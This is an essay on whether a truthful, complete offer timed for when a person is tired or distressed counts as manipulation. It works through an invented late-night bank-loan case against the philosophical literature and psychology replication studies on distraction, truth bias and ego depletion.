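# True Information at a Vulnerable Moment: When It Counts as Manipulation

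## The question, the loan case and the basic terms

Manipulation is a form of influence that philosophers usually distinguish from honest argument and from force or threats. Most familiar examples involve a lie, a half-truth or some pressure. But a sender can tell a person only the truth, leave nothing out, and still choose to tell her when she is exhausted, frightened, grieving or overloaded, because people in that state give in more easily. Philosophers disagree about whether that is manipulation and whether it wrongs her. The answer matters to lenders and hospitals and, more recently, to anyone who builds software that chooses when to send a message.

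### The loan case

This report uses one invented case throughout. Mara is trying to pay an overdue electricity bill from her phone. She doesn't have enough money in her account, and at 23:40 the payment fails for the third time. Seconds later, her banking app shows her an offer she did not ask for, a loan of £200 for thirty days with £224 to repay. The message gives the price, the repayment date and the charge for paying late. It also lists what she could do instead, such as asking the electricity company for instalments or waiting until payday. All of this is true, and it includes everything she would need to judge the loan.

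Now keep the offer fixed and vary the reason why it arrives at 23:40.

- *Chance.* The bank sends the offer to every customer at 23:40, when its servers are quiet. It is a coincidence that Mara's payment has just failed.
- *Exploiting.* The bank sends it at that moment because strained people accept more readily.
- *Needed.* The electricity company will add a £40 fee at midnight, as Mara knows from its last letter, and the bank writes while the loan can still save her money. (In the other versions there is no such fee.)
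- *Disclosed.* The bank has the same reason as in Exploiting, but adds a line that tells Mara so: it is writing now because people accept more often just after a payment has failed.
- *Learned.* Software tried many sending times, compared the acceptance figures and settled on this one. Nobody at the bank chose it.

An adaptive system is software that estimates a user's state and changes what it says, or when it says it, in response. The software in Learned is a simple example. Its only clue to Mara's state is the failed payment, which is a rough indicator.

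Suppose Mara accepts the loan at 23:40 but would have declined it at noon the next day. The timing effect is the difference between how a person responds to a message under strain and how she responds to the same message when calm. It should be equally large in Chance and Exploiting, since Mara is just as tired in both and reads the same words. Anyone who condemns Exploiting but excuses Chance therefore has to point to something about the bank, because judging only by what happens in Mara's head would mean treating the two cases alike. The timing effect is harder to isolate in Needed. By noon the £40 fee has already been charged and the loan can no longer prevent it, so Mara might decline because she has one less reason to borrow, rather than because she is calmer.

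The bank in Exploiting could say that an offer has to arrive at some time, and 23:40 is as good as any. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses the same defence of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is laid out that steer people without forcing them. The argument is that a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first, so choosing the order on purpose can't be manipulative. Noggle replies with the example of a man on a packed subway train, where passengers can't avoid bumping into each other, who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The fact that some bumping was inevitable doesn't excuse what he did. This reply seems right, and it removes the bank's defence. But it doesn't show that choosing when to send a true message is anything like pushing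 someone off a train.

### Manipulation and its neighbours

Rational persuasion is influence that works by giving a person reasons to assess. Coercion is influence by force, or by threats that leave no acceptable alternative. Manipulation is influence that is neither of these and that people usually think objectionable. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, draw much the same distinctions and add that people normally know when they are being persuaded or coerced.

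The loan offer is not coercion in any of the five versions. Nobody threatens Mara, and she can dismiss the message. The midnight fee in Needed comes from the electricity company, whether or not the bank writes. Mara may feel that she has no choice, but feeling pressured is a poor test of coercion. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025), the opening chapter of a book on manipulation, describes a gang member who threatens to beat a stranger unless he hands over his shoes, and then a bored rich man who offers a million dollars for the same shoes. The million may well be harder to resist than the threat, but most people would still call the threat coercive and the offer, at worst, manipulative.

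The offer's content looks like rational persuasion, because a person can weigh a price, terms and a list of alternatives. But its arrival at 23:40 gives her no reason to borrow, except in Needed, where the time directly affects what the loan is worth.

Not all influence outside persuasion and coercion is manipulation. Cohen points out that people smile at the clerk and dress up for a job interview in order to influence others without giving them reasons, and hardly anyone calls this manipulative. So the timing in Exploiting doesn't count as manipulation merely because it is neither persuasion nor coercion. The main accounts differ on what else is required. According to some, the influencer must exploit a weakness, while according to others he must induce a mistake or be indifferent to the other person's reasons. Cohen doubts that any definition will work.

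### Which influences, and what is wrong with them

Each version of the case raises two questions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, the identification question is which influences are manipulation, and the evaluation question is when and why manipulation is wrong. A common answer to why it is wrong is that it undermines a person's autonomy, which is both her capacity to govern her choices by her own values and reasoning and her exercise of that capacity.

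Answering one question doesn't always settle the other. One might think that the bank manipulates Mara in Exploiting but does her no serious wrong, because £24 is a fair price and she needed the money. Or one might deny that this is manipulation and still object that a decent bank doesn't look for customers at their lowest point. But the answers also constrain each other. Someone who defines manipulation as all influence besides persuasion and coercion, and holds that manipulation is always wrong, has to conclude that argument is the only legitimate way to influence anybody, which few would accept.

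An example from the philosopher Allen Wood, reported by Jongepier and Klenk (2022) in *Online manipulation*, a survey of the field, suggests that we can call something manipulation without condemning it. A politician at a rally silences a heckler by skilful manipulation when he could have had security drag the man out, and we might well applaud him. There is also a practical reason to leave wrongness out of the definition. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, we would be assuming what is in dispute by calling Exploiting manipulation.

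People who think manipulation is always objectionable rarely think it is always forbidden. They call it a pro tanto wrong, meaning that it is wrong in one respect but other considerations may outweigh that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where the bomb is. If manipulation is a pro tanto wrong, he may do it, but he has a reason to prefer an honest method if one is available. On a rival view, manipulation is merely prima facie wrong. There is a presumption against it, but in a case like the interrogator's that presumption can disappear completely, leaving nothing to regret. The difference could matter for Needed, if anyone thinks that version is manipulative at all. On the pro tanto view, the bank ought to consider whether it could have warned Mara at lunchtime, when she was rested, while on the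 prima facie view it may have done nothing wrong.

Most writers think manipulation requires an agent who acts intentionally. In support, Jongepier and Klenk repeat the philosopher Marcia Baron's observation that it would be strange to apologise for having manipulated someone without meaning to or noticing. Others require less. The philosopher Kate Manne, for example, thinks people can manipulate unwittingly. If intention is necessary, Chance is not manipulation, because the bank in that case gave no thought to Mara's condition. Learned is harder to classify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes nearly the same set-up, an algorithm that tries out notifications and keeps the ones that increase some target behaviour, and notes that it could end up with influences we would call manipulation if a human being had chosen them. No one at Mara's bank decided to write to tired people,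 but someone did decide that the software should pursue only acceptances, and it is not obvious whether that decision is enough to count as intention.

### Lasting vulnerability and passing strain

A decision vulnerability is a predictable condition in which a person weighs reasons less well or resists pressure less than usual. It must be predictable because a sender cannot plan around a condition that no one can foresee. Some decision vulnerabilities last for years or permanently, such as certain effects of old age or chronic illness. Strain is a temporary decision vulnerability, such as fatigue, frustration, fear, grief or high cognitive load. Cognitive load is the demand that current tasks place on a person's working memory and attention. At 23:40 Mara is tired, annoyed and trying to keep a balance, a bill and several due dates in her head. The case does not establish how much this impairs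 her judgement, which is a question for psychology.

*Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) offers a finer scheme. It separates inherent vulnerability, which comes from having a body and depending on others and varies with age, health and disability, from situational vulnerability, which comes from a person's circumstances. It also separates dispositional vulnerability, which is potential, from occurrent vulnerability, which is present now. For example, everyone could go hungry, but only some people are in danger of it today. The paper covers susceptibility to harm in general, but two of its points apply to decisions too.

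One is that the source of a vulnerability is distinct from its duration. Situational vulnerability, they write, may be short-term, intermittent or enduring, and they give the example of a family driven from its home by a flood. With insurance and government help, the family has a bad few weeks, but without them the damage may be permanent. Similarly, Mara's frustration will be gone by morning, but the shortage of money behind it may last for years. A bank that waits for her frustration to pass has dealt with that strain but leaves her as poor as before.

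The other is a warning against labelling whole groups as vulnerable. Rogers and colleagues criticise research-ethics rules that do this, because the label encourages others to overrule people who can decide for themselves, and because a label that covers nearly everyone no longer identifies anyone's particular need. The same objections apply to a label like "tired people at night", since Mara might have taken the loan at noon too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a related complaint by Sarah Skwire that two economists saw manipulation wherever poorer customers made choices the economists would not have made. Mara's acceptance of the loan is, by itself, very weak evidence that anything went wrong.

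### True and complete

Cohen gives an example of deceiving somebody without saying anything false. Someone asks whether Nicky is at home, and the speaker answers that Nicky is not home on Wednesdays. The answer is true, but today is not Wednesday, and the speaker knows that the other person thinks it is. "True" and "complete" therefore need separate definitions. A statement is true if it matches the facts. It is complete, for a given decision, if it includes everything the person needs to make that decision.

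The phrase "for a given decision" matters because no message contains everything, and what a sender chooses to include can also steer a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions nutrition labels, which might draw shoppers towards health and away from taste simply by being about nutrition. Mara's offer is complete about the loan and its alternatives, but it is less clear whether she also needs to know why it came at 23:40. If she does, the message in Exploiting is incomplete, and its fault may simply be that it withholds something relevant. The bank could answer that its motives don't change the £224, and Cohen would partly support it, since he denies any general duty to disclose one's intentions to others. The Disclosed version is meant to remove this issue. In it, Mara is still tired but knows everything, including the reason for the timing.

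### The puzzle

Giving people accurate information is usually seen as a respectful way to influence them. Susser and colleagues say that purely informational nudges, such as nutrition labels, are not manipulative because they encourage people to slow down and make a more informed decision. But playing on someone's weakness is usually a sign of manipulation. The same paper defines manipulation as covert influence that targets and exploits a person's "decision-making vulnerabilities". Its hypothetical examples include banks that aim advertisements for high-interest loans at financially desperate people, and those advertisements need not be false.

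Mara's offer has both features at once, at least in Exploiting. Its wording resembles the nutrition label and its timing resembles the loan advertisement.

Timing alone can draw a charge of manipulation. Cohen describes a shrewd beggar who follows a family until they walk into a shop that sells expensive chocolates, and only then asks the father for help. The father would not have stopped in the street a minute earlier, but now his hand is already in his pocket and his children are watching, so he gives. Cohen counts this as manipulation even though the father acts on his own values and makes no mistake. The example only partly fits Mara's case. The beggar picks a moment that makes the father's values vivid to him and embarrasses him a little, whereas the bank in Exploiting picks a moment when Mara may have trouble applying her values at all. That difference could make the bank's conduct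 worse than the beggar's, or a different kind of thing.

Dropping either half of the puzzle gives the wrong result in Needed or in Exploiting. One way to drop half is to hold that information shows respect only when it reaches a person who is in a state to use it. A nutrition label helps because people can stop and read it, and in Exploiting the bank writes at 23:40 precisely because Mara is less likely to stop. But a bank that followed this rule strictly would also keep quiet in Needed until she had slept, and she would wake up £40 poorer. The other way is to hold that a true and complete offer is fair at any hour, because adults can be trusted with the facts even when they are tired. That rule gets Needed right, but it also permits the bank in Exploiting to search its customers' worst evenings for the minute when they are least able to say no.

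## What strain does to judgement

Strain includes being tired, upset or busy. These conditions affect judgement in different ways, and the evidence that they make decisions worse is much stronger for some than for others. Most of the experiments measured opinions, memory or persistence at puzzles, and none of those described below tested how tired people respond to the offer of a loan.

### Distraction and the strength of arguments

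Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock published the classic experiments on distraction and persuasion in 1976. University students listened to a recorded message about tuition fees while noting where on a screen an X kept appearing. Some students saw few Xs or none, and others saw one every few seconds. One version of the message had strong arguments, and another had arguments that were easy to pick apart. Distraction made the weak version more persuasive and the strong version less so.

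Their explanation is that people listening with full attention think of objections to a weak argument and of further points in favour of a strong one. Distraction interrupts both. Under load, people's agreement therefore depends less on how good the arguments are and more on other things, such as who is speaking or how they feel, but they don't become more agreeable across the board.

A sender whose message is true and well supported should therefore avoid distracted people. If the loan really is Mara's best option, the bank is more likely to convince her at noon than at 23:40. If its acceptance figures show the opposite, the bank has some reason to suspect that the case for its loan persuades less well when people think about it carefully, though people might also accept at 23:40 because that is when they need money.

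But a message can be true and still make a weak case. Every sentence in Mara's offer could be accurate and borrowing could still be a poor choice, for instance because the electricity company would let her pay in instalments at no extra charge. The offer mentions instalments, but Mara still has to compare the two options, and load interrupts that kind of work. A complete offer therefore protects her less when she is overloaded than when she is rested.

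It is harder to say how far to trust the result. Researchers in 1976 rarely reported effect sizes, and the students gave opinions about a policy without having to act on them. Many Labs 3, a 2016 project that repeated ten psychology experiments at some twenty sites, did not confirm a related finding that people who enjoy thinking respond more to the quality of arguments. Luttrell, Petty and Xu did find this in 2017, using materials they considered a fairer test. The general pattern seems credible, but it would be rash to assume the effect is large.

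### Belief under load

Researchers have also tested whether busy people believe too much. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert took from Spinoza the idea that understanding a statement includes believing it, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. If that is right, mental load should make people accept false statements without making them reject true ones. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, showed people statements marked as true or false and sometimes interrupted them. Interruption made people more likely to mistake false statements for true ones, but not the reverse.

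The best-known demonstration came three years later, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993). Participants read two crime reports and recommended prison terms, knowing that text in black was true and text in red was false. The false statements made the crime look worse in one report and milder in the other. Half of the participants also had to press a button whenever a 5 appeared in a row of digits moving across the screen. According to an essay on Read the Sequences, an online collection of writings about reasoning, participants without the extra task recommended 7.03 years when the false statements made the crime look worse and 6.03 years when they made it look milder. Participants with the extra task recommended nearly twice as long a term when the false statements made the crime look worse as the 5.83 years they recommended when the statements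 made it look milder.

The digits had a very large effect, which a later team could not reproduce. In *The Power of the Truth Bias*, Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018) calculate that the original result, from 35 people, amounts to an effect of f = .68, on a scale where .40 counts as large. In their first experiment, 74 students heard the reports read by two speakers, one of whom they knew to be giving false information. Half of the students also counted forms of the French verb *avoir*. The second experiment, with 43 students, closely copied Gilbert's on-screen method. False statements swayed judgements in both experiments, but they did not sway the distracted students reliably more than the others. The distraction did impair memory in general.

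The second experiment also has a weakness. The busy students responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials, so some of them may have largely ignored the digits. Their memory still suffered, which suggests that the task took up some attention. Pantazi and colleagues say the discrepancy might be due to differences in the materials, and wonder whether today's students are better at multitasking. All these samples are small, so it's reasonable to doubt that load has the dramatic effect reported in 1993, though it may have a modest one.

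For Mara the more troubling part may be that the false statements influenced even the students who had no extra task and every chance to set them aside. *Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020) reports the same weakness in mock jurors and professional judges. Being calm and attentive evidently does not guarantee good judgement, so when we compare Mara at 23:40 with Mara at noon, her judgement is imperfect at both times.

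All of this research concerns false statements, and Mara's offer contains none. If she believes every word of it without a second thought, all her beliefs about the loan are correct. Gilbert's mechanism could affect her only through an idea she adds herself, such as that there is no other way to pay. She might dismiss that idea if she had a quiet minute. She might also dismiss it later, though possibly after she has signed. Gilbert and Osborne found in *Thinking Backward* that people who had formed a mistaken impression of someone while busy could sometimes correct it afterwards, though by no means always.

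### Depleted self-control

The third mechanism, ego depletion, is what people usually have in mind when they say that somebody was too tired to resist. The hypothesis is that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In an early experiment that Roy Baumeister and colleagues published in 1998, people who had to eat radishes and leave the chocolate alone gave up sooner on impossible puzzles. Baumeister later changed the theory. He now thinks a tired person still has willpower but is saving it, and will perform well if the reward is good enough.

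Hundreds of studies seemed to confirm the effect. Martin Hagger and colleagues pooled the published ones in 2010 and found an average effect of d = 0.62, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested person about 67 times in 100, compared with 50 if depletion had no effect.

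Journals prefer positive results, so the average effect across published studies can be far too high. To avoid that problem, Hagger organised a replication in which 23 or 24 laboratories (accounts differ) followed the same preregistered procedure. The Association for Psychological Science's *Replication Project Investigates Self-Control as Limited Resource*, a 2016 press release, reports that the effect did not appear among over 2,100 participants. Mindset Online's *Roy Baumeister's willpower research was the most cited in psychology* puts the result at d = 0.04, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

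Baumeister and his collaborator Kathleen Vohs objected that the procedure didn't test the theory. In a guest post, *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister complains that the organisers rejected the procedures he suggested because they wanted something quick that a computer could administer. He argues that people who have barely exerted themselves are not depleted. The objection is fair in principle, and Vohs then led a replication that largely addressed it.

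For *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues asked specialists in depletion to propose tasks, which the participating laboratories then rated. Twenty laboratories had people cross out the letter "e" in a text under different instructions, then timed how long they persisted with unsolvable puzzles. The other sixteen had people write a story, with or without awkward restrictions, then answer questions that required careful estimation. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people and found an effect of d = 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The data were four times as probable if there was no effect as if there was one of about the size the researchers had expected.

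But the team's exclusion rules removed 30% of participants, and with everyone included the effect was significant (d = 0.08). Baumeister says that the editor of one mixed replication, which appears to be this one, told the team to bury the successful analysis in an online supplement. The paper's abstract does report it, though, and 0.08 is hardly bigger than the 0.06 found with the exclusions. A more interesting, exploratory result is that depletion had a larger effect on people who reported more fatigue. People weren't randomly assigned to feel tired, so this could reflect some other difference between them, but it fits Baumeister's complaint about weak procedures.

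Two further projects found more support for ego depletion. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) found a small but significant effect of 0.10 across 12 laboratories, or 0.16 without participants who may have responded at random. Then Dang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting ego depletion*, made the first task more demanding. They found an effect between 0.31 and 0.35, with almost no variation between laboratories.

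| Replication | Laboratories | People | Effect (d) | Depleted person does worse than rested person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hagger, 2016 | 23 or 24 | over 2,100 | 0.04 | 51 times in 100 |
| Vohs and colleagues, 2021 | 36 | 3,531 | 0.06 | 52 times in 100 |
| *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect*, 2021 | 12 | 1,775 | 0.10 | 53 times in 100 |
| Dang and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 | 59 or 60 times in 100 |

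Baumeister thinks the 2025 study should settle the matter. Michael Inzlicht, who once worked on depletion and took part in the Vohs replication, disagrees. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he points out that the new procedure resembles those fatigue researchers use, and that nobody doubted fatigue. He accepts that hours of effort have reliable consequences. For example, doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics at the end of a long day, and hospital staff clean their hands less towards the end of a twelve-hour shift. But he rejects the claim that a few minutes of self-control do the same.

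So the two now disagree more about what the old theory deserves credit for than about whether exhausted people behave differently. Baumeister's defence of the hundreds of early studies is weaker. He argues that if they were flukes, there should be as many flukes in the opposite direction. But that would follow only if researchers and journals had been equally keen to publish those.

Inzlicht's side of the dispute is the one that helps with Mara's case. Crossing out letters for a few minutes probably has very little effect on a person's self-control, but a long, tiring day like Mara's probably has some. The antibiotics finding is closest to her situation because, on Baumeister's account, the tired doctors are giving in to patients who ask for the drugs. But the finding is harder to interpret than an experiment, since patients who come late in the day may differ from those who come early, and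 a doctor who is running behind has reasons to hurry that have nothing to do with willpower.

Suppose, as an illustration, that 20 in 100 calm customers would accept the loan and that strain shifted everyone's inclination to accept by the amounts in the table, though no experiment shows that it would. A shift of 0.06 would raise acceptances to about 22 in 100, and a shift of 0.33 to about 30. The smaller shift would make almost no difference to any one customer, but a bank that wrote to a million people under strain would sell about 17,000 more loans than if they were calm. Even with the larger shift, roughly two thirds of those who accepted would also have accepted when calm.

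### Fear, sadness and impatience

Different emotions affect judgement in different ways. After the attacks of September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues prompted a national sample of 973 Americans to feel either afraid or angry about terrorism. The frightened participants saw more risk and planned more precautions than the angry ones. A frightened person might therefore be easier to sell insurance to and harder to sell a gamble to. The effect of fear on someone considering a short-term loan is less clear, because the loan could resemble either one.

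Sadness seems to make people impatient. In three experiments published in 2013 as *The Financial Costs of Sadness*, Lerner, Ye Li and Elke Weber asked participants to choose between money now and more money later. The typical sad participant accepted 13% to 34% less than the typical neutral one to avoid waiting three months. If a neutral participant would take £80 today, for example, a sad one would take between £53 and £70. Disgust had no such effect, so the cause was not simply feeling bad. The sad participants wanted money immediately, and were no more impatient than neutral ones when both payments were in the future.

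This is the finding that applies most directly to borrowing, because a loan brings money tonight and a bill in thirty days. But it rests on three experiments by one team, a much narrower basis than the research on depletion now has. Laboratories can also induce only mild, brief sadness. Real grief may have a stronger effect or a different one, such as making money seem unimportant.

People are also bad at predicting how they will act in a different emotional state. In 2012, Leaf Van Boven and colleagues asked students whether they would perform something embarrassing in public for money. The students were more willing when the performance was hypothetical or far off than when they actually faced it. Those whom the researchers had first made afraid gave more cautious predictions. Psychologists call this an empathy gap, in which a calm person underestimates how much a strong feeling would change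 what she wants.

So at noon Mara may see no need to protect herself against offers at 23:40, for example by switching off the app's messages. A bank that has watched thousands of customers accept or decline offers late at night may predict her reaction better than she can.

### Cholbi's argument and Brooks's reply

The philosopher Michael Cholbi recognized early how ego depletion could be used to manipulate people. In *The implications of ego depletion for the ethics and politics of manipulation*, Cholbi (2014) describes arranging a person's surroundings so that they first strain her self-control and then present the choice that somebody wants her to make. He calls this ambient manipulation. Philosophers usually imagine a manipulator acting directly and secretly on another person's mind, but ambient manipulation acts through the surroundings and works even when the person who arranged them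 is absent.

*Manipulation, character, and ego depletion* (Brooks, 2017) retells Cholbi's example of a supermarket shopper who has decided, after considering everything, that he shouldn't buy chocolate or cigarettes. He spends an hour comparing prices, recipes and nutritional labels, and then finds both at the checkout. According to Cholbi, depletion produces a desire that keeps the shopper from recognising his own considered judgement, so he isn't simply giving in to temptation while knowing better. He acts on a reason such as being tired and needing sugar, which he would say was no good reason the next day, when he was rested.

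Nobody has lied to the shopper, and the label on the chocolate may be accurate, so the case closely resembles Mara's. One difference is that the supermarket at least partly causes its customers' tiredness, whereas the bank in Exploiting finds Mara already tired. Another is that the shopper had made up his mind about chocolate before he came in, but we aren't told whether Mara had a settled view about borrowing.

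More broadly, Cholbi concludes that depletion probably helps to keep people poor, so theorists of justice should pay attention to it. Cholbi also concludes that character matters less than Plato and Aristotle believed, because tired people often act in ways that don't reflect who they are. Aaron Brooks's reply is mainly about character.

The first part relies on Aristotle's distinction between three kinds of people. A virtuous person has no desire for what he judges he shouldn't have. A continent person has the desire but masters it, and an incontinent person has it and gives in. Brooks argues that depletion can't make the virtuous shopper buy cigarettes, since he doesn't want any. The incontinent shopper buys them, but giving in is in character for him. Only the continent shopper acts out of character, so Cholbi's conclusion holds at most for people like him.

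This may save Aristotle's view, but it does very little to defend the supermarket. Suppose Mara is the kind of person who gives in when she's tired. Her acceptance would then reveal something about her character, but the bank would still have chosen its moment because of that trait.

Brooks's second argument is a stronger objection to Cholbi. The experimenters never asked participants what they judged best, all things considered, or whether they had that judgement in mind when they acted. So the experiments can't show that depletion hides people's judgements from them, as Cholbi says it does. To test that, researchers would have to first record what people judge best, then deplete some of them, and then check what they choose and whether they had their earlier judgement in mind. Brooks isn't sure that such a study is possible.

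On the original definition, a depleted person is less able or willing to make any deliberate choice. Cholbi also notices that this doesn't explain why she would choose what the manipulator wants. He explains it by her desires, which take no effort to follow. But Mara may have no desire for a loan, and the easiest thing to do with a message at 23:40 is often to swipe it away. Her tiredness helps the bank only if accepting is easier than declining, or if the loan promises relief from something that is bothering her, as the failed payment might well be.

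Both philosophers wrote when the evidence for depletion looked stronger than it does now (Brooks grants its existence for the sake of argument). If brief efforts have almost no effect, Cholbi's argument fails for any scheme that relies on a few tedious choices just before the one that counts. The replications don't settle whether an hour in a supermarket, which falls somewhere between those brief tasks and a long shift, has an effect. His argument still holds for people who are really exhausted. It also doesn't need depletion, because someone who arranges choices could rely on distraction or sadness in the same way. But we can't assume that everyone who is tired has lost their self-control, so a critic of the bank has to show that the kind of strain it picked has the effect it was counting on.

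### Three effects of strain

Suppose a bank has good evidence that its customers accept more loans just after a failed payment. At least three things could be happening to these customers, and what we might object to is quite different in each case.

Mara might weigh the reasons badly. She sees the £200 and the £24 but doesn't take in the line about instalments, or never gets as far as comparing it with the loan. Petty's experiments are the best evidence for this effect. Mara is still acting on her own judgement, which at that moment favours the loan.

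Or she might weigh them well but fail to act on the result. She concludes that she should ring the electricity company in the morning, but taps "accept" because she wants the evening to be over. Philosophers call this weakness of will, and some of them include it in their definitions of manipulative pressure. The depletion research is supposed to be about this effect, but puzzles and letter-crossing measure it only indirectly (see Brooks's second argument). Cholbi's shopper falls between the two cases, since he has a considered judgement but can't bring it to mind at the checkout.

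The last possibility is that Mara's judgement is sound. She takes in the whole message and decides that going to bed with the bill paid is worth £24 to her. Her priorities tonight differ from her priorities at noon, but a person in trouble has good reason to care more about getting out of it. In Needed she also saves money, because paying £24 avoids a £40 fee. Some of what psychologists record as impatience or excessive caution may be reasonable in the same way, as when someone who expects to be cut off next week prefers money now.

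The bank's acceptance figures look the same in all three cases. Asking Mara the next day would help somewhat. If she says she never noticed the line about instalments, that suggests the first effect, and if she says she knew at the time that it was a mistake, that suggests the second. Regret alone is much weaker evidence, because the empathy gap also affects how people remember their past feelings. At noon, rested and with the bill paid, Mara may call the loan foolish partly because she no longer remembers how badly she wanted the evening to end.

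## How a true message can steer a choice

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) argues that a person can manipulate someone even with good reasons and sound arguments. Many philosophers hold instead that a manipulator always either bypasses the other person's reasoning, as brainwashing would, or subverts it, for instance with a lie or a scare. On their view, someone who supplies only accurate information would not seem to be manipulating, since people need facts to reason well.

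A speaker who tells only the truth can still steer a choice through wording, omission, timing, or reasons chosen for their effect. Mara's bank uses timing, and comparing that with the other methods helps show what, if anything, is wrong with it.

### Framing

Gorin describes a doctor, Rasmussin, whose patient Ms Jackson is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She demands an expensive treatment for an ailment that won't kill her. The doctor thinks the treatment would be wasted on her and has already decided not to provide it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. Rather than tell her that ninety per cent of patients survive the treatment, he tells her that ten per cent do not, which is equally true, and she decides it is too risky.

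The two figures carry the same information, and Ms Jackson could have worked out the other one by subtracting ten from a hundred. But Gorin asks us to assume that she would have kept demanding the treatment if she had heard the other figure. She wants anything that might improve her health or lengthen her life, so by her own standards the wording shouldn't have changed her mind.

Gorin calls this case Futile Treatment, and he uses it to show that a manipulator need not interfere with anybody's reasoning. In another of his examples, officials frighten the public through a compliant press and then push through a law that increases their own power. The officials create the fear they exploit, whereas Dr Rasmussin only uses a bias that Ms Jackson already had. The bank in Exploiting is like him in this respect. A bank that caused Mara's payment to fail would be more like the officials.

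Ms Jackson, however, thinks she is turning down a treatment that nobody was ever going to give her. Gorin acknowledges in a note that she doesn't really refuse it, but this means the doctor also deceives her about her situation, and we may be reacting to that deception.

In *Manipulation and Deception*, Cohen (2018) describes two neighbouring shops that charge three per cent more for credit card payments than for cash. One shop's sign calls the difference a surcharge for using a card. The other shop's sign calls it a discount for cash, and the shop knows that most people will wrongly conclude that it is cheaper than its neighbour. Cohen counts the second sign as manipulation, although it is accurate and hides no price.

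A sender can usually cancel the effect of one frame by including the other. Mara's bank could describe its charge as £24 or as an annual rate of about 297% (12% every thirty days, compounded). Both are true, and the bank would be harder to accuse of framing if its offer gave both. But whichever wording it chose would be the same whether it sent the offer at noon or at 23:40.

### Selection

Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines two people, Anna and Bob, discussing abortion. Anna knows some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her strong pro-choice position. She accepts that they are true but thinks he would draw the wrong conclusion from them, so she doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this "rational manipulation" and defines it by five conditions:

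1. The speaker is trying to persuade the listener of something.
2. She believes that it is true and rationally justified.
3. She knows a fact that the listener might treat as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this fact out because she fears that it would mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to leave it out.

Anna isn't trying to fool Bob, and everything she tells him is relevant and correct. Breakey objects that Bob presumably wants to decide using all the evidence he would consider relevant, and Anna has secretly decided for him what counts as relevant. Bob could look for the missing facts elsewhere, but nothing has given him a reason to.

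The fourth and fifth conditions exclude many ordinary omissions. A speaker with two minutes may use them on what she thinks are her best points. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesman will present his own side. But burying an awkward fact in small print to suppress it counts as omitting it.

Anna at least leads Bob towards what she believes is the truth. But selected true facts can also lead someone away from a choice she already had right. Suppose an investor is choosing between two funds. She expects the first to return 1% a year and the second 2%, but the true figures are 1/2% and 2/3%. She is too optimistic about both but ranks them correctly. An adviser then shows her accurate results for the second fund only.

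| What she has seen | Her estimate for the first fund | Her estimate for the second fund | Her choice | What it really returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No results | 1 | 2 | Second | 2/3 |
| Results for the second fund | 1 | 2/3 | First | 1/2 |
| Results for both funds | 1/2 | 2/3 | Second | 2/3 |

A few years of data are enough to change her mind. If she gives her initial guess the same weight as one year's result, three years averaging 2/3% lower her estimate for the second fund to exactly 1%, the same as for the first. A fourth such year lowers it to about 0.93%, and she switches. Her beliefs are now more accurate, but she will earn less, because her choice depended on how the two funds compared and the adviser corrected only her estimate of the second.

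An adviser who had both sets of results and showed her only one to sell the first fund would plainly be misleading her, which is worse than rational manipulation. He would not be a rational manipulator in Breakey's sense, because he doesn't believe that the first fund is better, but Breakey says that conduct can fall outside the definition and still be wrong. An adviser who only had results for the second fund would do the same harm innocently.

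Mara's offer guards against this by describing the alternatives as well as the loan. Adding more facts would not necessarily make it safer. Cohen points out that a speaker can mislead people with the whole truth, for example by giving a patient so much detail about an operation that she understands less than she would from a short summary. Similarly, a forty-page version of Mara's offer might contain everything she needed but be too long for her to use at 23:40.

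### Good reasons used as tools

Ms Jackson and the investor both end up with something they wouldn't have wanted if they had seen the matter clearly. A defender of the view Gorin attacks can therefore say that reasoning is meant to help people get what they themselves want, that it failed to do so here, and that manipulation always involves such a failure. (Gorin doubts this even for framing, which he thinks could help a severely depressed patient act on her own considered judgement.) His next case, Lucrative Suicide, involves no such failure.

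Jacques has concluded, after long reflection, that without God life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he is content to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. James uses no tricks, and Jacques reasons as he should, given what he believes and values.

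One could reply that the broader purpose of reasoning is to guide people to what they really have reason to do. By that standard Jacques's reasoning did fail, because a godless universe is not a good reason for suicide, and James took advantage of his belief that it was. The philosopher Claudia Mills holds a similar view, that a manipulator passes off bad reasons as good ones. But Mills also says that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good. Gorin points out that these two claims can conflict, because sometimes the reason that works best is a good one.

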